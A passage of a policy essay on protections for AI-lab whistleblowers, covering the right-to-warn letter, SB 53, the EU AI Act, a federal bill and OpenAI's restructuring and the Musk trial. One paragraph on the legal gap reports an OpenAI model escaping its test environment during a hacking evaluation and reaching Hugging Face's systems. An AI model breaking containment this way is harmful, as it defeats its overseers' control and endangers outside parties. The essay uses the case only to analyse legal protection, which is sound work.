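The companies had acknowledged the danger, but none had promised to let employees talk about it. So the letter is only partly an immanent critique. The signatories took their premise about risk from the companies and then made new demands. They also rejected OpenAI's public claim that its unusual structure would keep the mission ahead of profit. Kokotajlo gave a more personal version of this criticism in posts on X, which VentureBeat summarised. He said that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it never did.

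The signatories argued that companies cannot be relied on to share information voluntarily, yet they asked those companies to promise to let employees share it. One possible reason is that outsiders can check this promise much more easily than a promise to disclose. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has disclosed everything important about a model, but a fired employee can say publicly that the company fired them for speaking. The signatories may also have hoped to influence lawmakers.

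### The four principles

The letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
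3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the public as well, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should try it before going public. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". This gives companies a reason to build the process, because they would then be entitled to hear concerns first. The signatories did not say who should decide whether a process is adequate, and a company and an angry employee would probably disagree.

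How much the principles would allow depends on what counts as confidential. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defined confidential information as anything about the company that is not public. Trade secrets are a much smaller part of this, limited to information about how the systems work that another organisation could use to copy them to the company's disadvantage. Records of internal discussions are confidential but not trade secrets, and so are facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

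| Principle | What an employee could disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| First | Opinions and public information | Anyone |
| Second | Confidential information about a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| Third | The same, without trade secrets | The public as well |
| Fourth | All confidential information about a concern | The public, after other processes fail |

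Saunders illustrated each principle with an imaginary company, AICorp. Under the second principle, a telephone line to a single board member who can identify the caller is inadequate, because that person can keep an embarrassing concern quiet. A report should reach every director and suitable outsiders at the same time. The independent organisation would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. The fourth principle protects an employee who reports a concern, gets no reply within the 30 days that company policy allows, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. It does not protect her if she ignores the process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

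The third principle is probably the most radical, though the fourth sounds more dramatic. Saunders gave the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. He thought an employee should be able to report this publicly, since it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Under the third principle, the employee could do so without trying any other channel first. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, in which the signatories accept that concerns should go through an internal process once a good one exists. Saunders conceded that the principles were not fully precise and that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out the details.

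### Objections

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who directs a centre on the safety of machine intelligence, expected the letter to explain the dangers of AI. In *The Open Letter*, he called it baffling that the signatories worried instead about "a piece of paper they signed". He agreed that whistleblowers need protection, but thought that people who believed the danger was serious should speak and accept the consequences. He wrote that they were smart people who could write books if OpenAI took all their money.

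Hammond is right that the letter contains no specific allegation about any model or company. The former OpenAI employees could have offered more, since most of them were now free to argue from public information. But he treats the legal obstacles as a distraction from the substance, when they kept the signatories from supplying much of it. Saunders supported the signatories' case three months later, when he gave a Senate subcommittee his specific allegation about OpenAI's security. Very few people will come forward if they must be willing to lose most of their wealth to do so, as Kokotajlo was.

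Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later led its Mission Alignment team, objected to the right to warn because he worried that disclosures of this kind would destroy trust inside a laboratory. If product staff think that a safety researcher may publish what they say, they will stop inviting that researcher to sensitive meetings. The researcher will learn about problems later, or not at all, and lose the chance to fix them quietly. On this view, the right to warn could make AI less safe even if every employee who used it acted in good faith.

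The objection is strongest against the third principle, which would let an employee publish internal discussions without trying anything else first. Engineers find flaws partly by talking about them frankly, and a frank remark can look terrible in a newspaper. The objection is weaker against the second principle, because a regulator or independent body can investigate a remark without publishing it. Achiam's argument also assumes that safety staff can fix problems from inside. Leike said he had tried this as head of alignment and failed.

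OpenAI replied that its employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. It had also just formed its Safety and Security Committee. The reply did not address the signatories' objection that employees could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". An employee who took a concern about Altman to the committee would have been taking it to a body he sat on at the time.

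### What the companies put in writing

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy lets employees use the company's anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. By then, OpenAI had met most of the letter's first principle by ending its standard non-disparagement clauses. It had met part of the second, but had not given employees an independent organisation to report to, and it had not accepted the third or fourth.

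Anthropic made similar promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. In the October 2024 version, it promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clauses existed. This second promise is about as broad as the first principle, which covers only criticism related to risk. In his essay, Saunders quoted a broader wording that covered any criticism of the company.

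The policies were worth having, since most company problems are probably best solved internally. But both companies wrote their own rules and could change them, and an employee who suffered retaliation would have to persuade a court that an internal policy was enforceable. Neither company agreed to protect employees who disclosed confidential information to the public, so that protection would have to come from a law.

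### The gap in the law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Congress has protected workers in one field at a time, usually after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the accounting fraud at Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the gaps this leaves for people who work on AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is legal, but it protects only government employees. In the private sector, federal law protects only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which mostly don't include the dangers AI workers warn about. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

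Sayidali and colleagues give a realistic example. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during an evaluation of its hacking ability, used a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee believes beforehand that the test environment will not contain the model, but her managers disagree and no rule forbids the test. She tells a regulator and later, when nothing happens, a newspaper.

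Under the federal law in force at the end of 2026, she would probably have no protection at either stage. She has no crime to report, and she has nothing to report to the SEC unless OpenAI has misled its investors about the danger. Her employer could fire her for breaching confidentiality. If she worked in New York, state law would protect her report to the regulator, but most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers work in California.

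### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and they may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the directors. The law therefore makes part of the letter's second principle compulsory for the largest companies, but it leaves out the independent organisation.

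The protection is narrow in two ways. First, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the law protects a safety warning only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this could happen, but not proof that it will. That standard might be hard to meet in the Hugging Face example. A model loose on the internet could conceivably do a billion dollars of damage, but a careful engineer might expect only an embarrassing break-in, and saying so would weaken her protection.

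SB 53 also limits who can report, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. The person running the hacking test would qualify. An engineer from another team who noticed a hole in the test environment probably would not, nor would a contractor. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, might have had to show that his job qualified before anyone considered his warning.

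SB 53 also protects employees who report that their company has violated SB 53 itself, and this protection may matter more. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If OpenAI had written in its framework that it would test its containment before such an evaluation, and had then skipped the test, the employee could report a violation without estimating any deaths. When Adler and Saunders complained about weakened or broken safety commitments, those commitments were voluntary. An employee in California who makes a similar complaint about a published framework can now have legal protection.

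However, the company still writes the framework, and it can replace a precise commitment with a vague one as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law therefore discourages a company from breaking its promises but does little to stop it from promising less.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. That extension applied from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025.

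The employee must still report a breach, as under the old approach, but the AI Act's duties are unusually broad. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and safety. An employee who thinks that a model on the European market is seriously dangerous, and that her employer is doing too little about it, will usually be able to describe this as a breach. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and the employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true.

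The Hugging Face example shows that an employee worried about a laboratory test might have no breach to report, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Member states also carry out the directive through their own employment laws, which help a researcher in Dublin or Paris much more than one in San Francisco.

The directive does cover more kinds of people than SB 53, including former employees, contractors and people who work for a contractor or supplier.

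### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley, who had questioned Altman about the exit agreements, introduced a federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, and it would apply in three situations:

- The employer breaks a federal law while developing, deploying or using AI.
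- A lapse in security could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
- The employer fails "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The rule on security lapses would fit Saunders's testimony about GPT-4 almost exactly, and he would not have had to show that the theft of the model endangered anyone. The rule on dangers addresses the right to warn letter. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, cited the letter's signatories as examples of the insiders that accountability depends on.

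In the example, the employee could tell a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a manager with authority to act. If OpenAI then fired her, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

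Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but find several gaps in it. Their critique has the same title as the bill. They work for two organisations that campaign on AI whistleblowing and AI risk, and three of the four also wrote the article about the Hugging Face case, so the two texts are not independent.

They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an adequate response. OpenAI might have held a meeting, added a monitor to the test environment and argued that this was enough. They recommend deleting the words, so that reporting a substantial and specific danger would be sufficient.

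The deletion seems sensible, but Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the burden. The bill protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. She would have to show that it was reasonable to think the monitor inadequate, which is easier than proving it inadequate. Asking whether the company responded also has some merit, since a warning is less urgent if the managers have already solved the problem. Still, an employee deciding whether to risk her career would want to know in advance what a judge would consider appropriate, and it might take years of cases to find out.

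The bill would not protect some people who know a lot about dangerous models. AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. If a tester discovered that the company had published only the favourable results, the tester would have no protection against retaliation by the company, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Gitau and colleagues compare this with the early history of Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company. Congress later amended the law.

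The bill would also give only partial protection against another episode like OpenAI's exit agreements. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. But the bill contains no equivalent of the SEC rule that forbids companies from impeding reports. A company could still put a threatening clause in its paperwork, and an employee with a week to sign might not know that the clause was void. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC rule.

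They also want the bill to mention equity. Suppose a researcher with a $300,000 salary and $1 million of equity vesting each year loses a year's work. Double back pay would be $600,000 for salary alone, or $2.6 million with equity included. Courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, which may be most of what senior staff at AI companies stand to lose.

Even under a good law, an employee could have trouble proving why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, an employee in such a dispute would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal.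 The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the company can show otherwise.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill has plenty of support outside Congress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of it to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one of that committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor, and shows no action since the bill was referred to the committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

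In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried again, filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as amendment 6115, one of well over two hundred filed that day, and shows that it "was ordered to lie on the table", meaning that it was available for a vote but the Senate had not approved or rejected it.

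The Senate may never have voted on the whistleblower protections. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the House had passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but that the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor, in a vote of 50 to 46. The two chambers could therefore begin negotiating a final text from the Senate committee's version, without debating amendments filed by individual senators. The negotiators could still add the whistleblower protections.

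The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft from June 2026, has a section on whistleblowers. None of these proposals appeared to have become law by the beginning of December. Two and a half years after the letter, an American employee who warned a regulator about a lawful but dangerous model depended mainly on California's statute for protection.

### From the regulator to the newspaper

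A protected report may not lead to any action. In the example, the test is legal, so the regulator who hears about it may have no power to stop it. California's attorney general can seek fines for violations of SB 53, but not for a danger that doesn't violate the law. The federal bill would protect the employee who makes a report, but it wouldn't require anyone to act on it. The employee in the example then goes to the newspaper.

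| Law | Tells a regulator | Tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law in December 2026 | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| New York law | Protected, if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected if she works on safety risks and reasonably fears a catastrophe | Not protected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protected if she can point to a breach | Protected under certain conditions |
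| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if she reasonably believes the response was inadequate | Not protected |

Only the EU's rules come close to the letter's fourth principle. An employee who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities don't take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. An employee can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or no action. These conditions resemble the ones Saunders described for Eve, except that the deadline is for the government to act rather than the company.

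Gitau and colleagues want to add a similar rule to the federal bill, covering cases where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. Achiam's worry about trust applies here, and details of a dangerous model or a security flaw could also help people who want to exploit them. Congress could reasonably decide that such information should go only to officials, but that choice makes much more sense if the officials can act on it.

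The federal bill contains an indirect route to the public. An employee could take her concern to any member of Congress, who could then question the company at a hearing or ask her to testify, as the Senate subcommittee did with Saunders. She would need to find an interested member before the test began.

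## Enforcing OpenAI's mission through courts and attorneys general

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers, but they don't require employers to pursue their missions. OpenAI has that obligation because it began as a charity, and the law limits how a charity's directors can use its property. In April 2025, former employees tried to hold the company to this obligation, first in Elon Musk's lawsuit and then in a letter to two state attorneys general.

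### How a charity's purpose binds it

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation whose articles of incorporation define its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out "the private gain of any person". The articles bind OpenAI more firmly than its Charter or a blog post does. People give to a charity for its declared purpose, and its directors hold its assets for that purpose, so they can't redirect those assets to another good cause just because they now prefer it.

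In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's highest court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A transaction that clearly threatens that purpose is not legally binding, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous to name, so states give that job to their attorneys general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there. Other people usually lack standing, the right to bring a particular case, since otherwise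 anyone with a grievance could sue a charity. Directors and some people with a special interest in the charity are exceptions, but a former employee who thinks the directors have betrayed the mission normally has to persuade an attorney general to act.

OpenAI's duty to humanity is enforceable, but it is vague, and directors have wide discretion over how to pursue a broad purpose. It is much easier to challenge a decision to give up control of the company than a decision to release a model early.

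### OpenAI's need for capital

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. This corporation would run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general supervise OpenAI's business through the nonprofit, so they would have lost nearly all their power over the business.

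OpenAI argued that it could not pursue its mission without far more money, and its Charter does commit it to staying at the leading edge of AI. In a court filing quoted by Not for Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the plan, OpenAI said that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to investors and staff. Its recent investors had insisted on the right to withhold funding, or take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

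The cost of training leading models is a strong argument for having investors. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and Microsoft alone later put in about a hundred times as much. Even a charity with perfect control over a laboratory would do little for humanity if the laboratory could not afford to train a leading model.

The argument gives weaker support for ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said investors objected to the unfamiliar capped returns, and a company can remove a cap without changing who is in charge. Investors may also have disliked the board's power after seeing it fire Altman. But OpenAI eventually completed its restructuring at a valuation of about $500 billion with the nonprofit keeping part of its control, so the nonprofit evidently didn't have to give up all control for OpenAI to raise money.

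### The brief and the letter

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case to let them file an amicus brief, which offers a court information or arguments from people outside the lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025). They wrote that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

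Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure* reports that the twelve former employees also said nonprofit control was no formality, and was a key reason they and many others had joined. If so, OpenAI had used the structure to attract scarce researchers who could have worked elsewhere, and was proposing to drop it after they had done the work. Twelve people can't establish why hundreds of others took their jobs, especially since OpenAI also offered very valuable equity. But OpenAI had made every employee sign an agreement that the Charter came before their financial interest, so it clearly wanted recruits to take the arrangement seriously.

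Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She was deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims, which depended on whether his allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. The brief contained factual assertions, and she found that it did not help her with the legal issues. Her refusal is therefore almost no evidence about whether the former employees were right.

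Former employees also appealed to state attorneys general, which did not require a court's permission. In an open letter dated 17 April, ten former employees joined academics and campaigners in asking Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California to stop the restructuring. The ten included Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Krueger. Three Nobel laureates also signed. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, said he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", according to MarketBeat.

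The signatories mainly argued that building AGI is only one way of pursuing OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI must give it up if it gets in the way of that mission. They quoted Brockman, who said in 2019 that "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and pointed out that the Charter might one day require OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. They also quoted Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, in which he listed nonprofit control, capped profits and a mostly independent board as safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The signatories wanted to know what had changed since then.

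In their view, no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear development selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The money might do a lot of good, but it would not buy comparable influence over the bomb.

They answered OpenAI's point about competition by asking why humanity should care whether OpenAI wins. A competitive advantage serves the mission only if the world is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals. They wrote that the best reason to believe this was OpenAI's status as a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, which it proposed to give up. They expected OpenAI to reply that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one does, and answered that OpenAI could then lend its staff and computers to another American developer.

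OpenAI could still say that it trusts its own safety work more than its rivals', whatever its legal form. The signatories tried to counter this reply by listing OpenAI's failings. Some, such as the exit agreements, are well documented. But the signatories also stated without qualification that OpenAI had reneged on giving a fifth of its compute to its safety team, which is a stronger claim than the wording of that pledge supports. Even so, they were right that OpenAI should have to justify removing the safeguards, because it had told the public for years that these protected the mission and had not explained why the mission would be safer without them.

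### The conditions of October 2025

On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, before any of the former employees wrote to her, and her office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The letter probably helped by giving the two elected officials a detailed legal argument and some famous supporters.

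Jennings spent the following months negotiating, with her own lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. On 28 October, she said that she would not object to the restructuring, on conditions that included the following:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and it can remove them.
- The corporation has the same mission as the nonprofit, and uses the Charter's principles to carry it out.
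- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, at first Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

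The Charter condition gives critics good reason to hold OpenAI to the Charter rather than to the second set of principles that Altman published in April 2026.

Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions to the two attorneys general. It calls the resulting plan a substantial improvement on the original but still contrary to the charitable mission. The table below uses the statement's comparison.

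| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond its votes as a minority shareholder | Safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the offer to stop competing stand? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the Charter |
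| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

The conditions are far more enforceable than most of OpenAI's earlier promises, because an attorney general can go to court over them. The company's senior executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter. But the conditions leave out much of what the departing employees complained about. Kokotajlo objected to OpenAI's lobbying against a safety bill, and Not for Private Gain criticizes the omission of lobbying from the decisions in which the mission must come first. The conditions probably don't cover Hitzig's fears about advertising either, unless someone could present them as a safety issue.

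A more serious weakness is that the two boards consist of almost the same people. At the time of the restructuring, only one of the nonprofit's directors did not also sit on the corporation's board, and the conditions require only two within a year. This overlap greatly weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors, because its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the nonprofit. The corporation has adopted the Charter, but it did not write the promise to stop competing into its certificate of incorporation, which Not for Private Gain says would be needed to make the promise legally binding.

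The coalition also worries about the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which takes effect if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The temptation may be fairly mild, since a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of only about 17 percent a year. But it would become much stronger if the price were just short of the target as the deadline approached.

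Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He had a point, because an official's decision not to object is not a court ruling that OpenAI's earlier conduct was lawful, and Musk wanted a court to decide that question.

### The trial

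Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued on the grounds that his gift had gone to a purpose he never agreed to. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, according to Fortune (2026). He still alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which it held his money, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had been unjustly enriched as a result. He asked the court to undo the for-profit conversion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and make the defendants pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

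Musk's lawyers called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had left OpenAI in late 2024 after it dissolved her team. She testified that the company was very research-focused when she joined and people there commonly talked about AGI and safety. She said it became "more like a product-focused organization" over time. Piedmont Exedra's court report quotes her as saying that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without the kind of work her team had done.

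Campbell also told the jury that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

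This is better evidence than a general impression of a changing culture, because it concerns a known model and whether a specific review had happened. However, Microsoft released the model. The incident suggests that OpenAI could not, or did not, make its largest investor wait for a safety check, which is somewhat different from skipping the check itself. It also bears on the case for outside capital, since Microsoft was the partner that supplied the money and computers.

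The defence lawyers pressed Campbell on that case. She agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but said that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer distinguishes building AGI from achieving the mission, as did the letter to the attorneys general and her farewell message to colleagues. She said that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined.

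She made two other admissions that helped OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023 because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She also said, calling her opinion speculative, that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

Former director Tasha McCauley testified by video that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Musk's lawyers then called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model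 turned out to be safe. His testimony is not evidence that these events happened, because he was giving an opinion about assumed facts.

Schizer also thought that the nonprofit had given up value to Microsoft and others without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer responded that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer said only that it could have had more. This was probably OpenAI's strongest argument, at least about money. But a well-funded nonprofit may still have lost its influence over the company, and the former employees cared more about that influence.

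Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He rejected the accusation that he had stolen a charity, and said that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI or a merger with Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers added that Musk had originally supported a for-profit arm and that his donations had no conditions attached.

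### Helping a competitor

Former staff who wanted OpenAI to put safety before profit were now helping Musk, the owner of xAI, a rival for-profit AI company. OpenAI (2025) told the court that Musk had made it "his project to take down OpenAI" and to seize the technological lead for himself. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem.

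None of this shows that OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said that he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general. That position is coherent, and it is closer to immanent critique, which judges an organization by its own commitments, than much of what he said about the dangers of AI. xAI is a for-profit company with no charitable purpose to betray, so Campbell's comparison hurts Musk's image as a guardian of safety more than it hurts his legal claim.

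The sponsor does matter in other ways. Musk's lawyers chose which former employees testified for his side and what to ask them, so the jury did not hear a fair sample of opinion among OpenAI's staff. Cross-examination partly corrected this and drew out Campbell's concessions. The remedy Musk sought is more troubling. He wanted the $150 billion to go to the nonprofit, not himself, but removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its structure could have badly disrupted xAI's main competitor. A researcher who believed xAI was less careful than OpenAI could reasonably have thought Musk's claim justified and still feared what would happen if he won.

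The letter to the attorneys general avoided most of this difficulty because neither official, unlike Musk, owned an AI company. But attorneys general decide for themselves whether to act, and they can settle for less than the people who write to them want. Musk was willing to pay for a trial, where OpenAI's leaders had to answer questions under oath.

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed both claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

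Musk filed the case in August 2024. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that the harm he alleged occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim and before 5 August 2022 for the second. The jurors found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, or whether anyone had profited unjustly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had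 himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

OpenAI won the case, but no court has found that it was faithful to its mission. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. "Technicality" is roughly fair, although time limits exist for good reasons, and OpenAI had raised many billions of dollars while Musk waited. The verdict does not support his claim that they stole a charity. The strongest point in favor of his case on the merits is that in January the judge thought the evidence was strong enough to need a trial.

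Even a full verdict would have left much of the former employees' criticism unresolved, because the claims concerned what OpenAI did with a charity's assets, not how carefully it developed its models. A jury could have found the restructuring lawful or unlawful without deciding whether OpenAI had neglected safety research.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact backed by solid evidence. No ruling on an appeal appears to have been made public by early December 2026. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those claims are about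 competition, so they would not settle what OpenAI owes to humanity.

The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, and the jury's finding about what he knew in 2021 does not affect whether they could sue. They are unlikely to challenge a restructuring they agreed not to oppose. But if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duty. Their standing would not depend on a donation from Musk or anyone else.

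## Resignations from Anthropic

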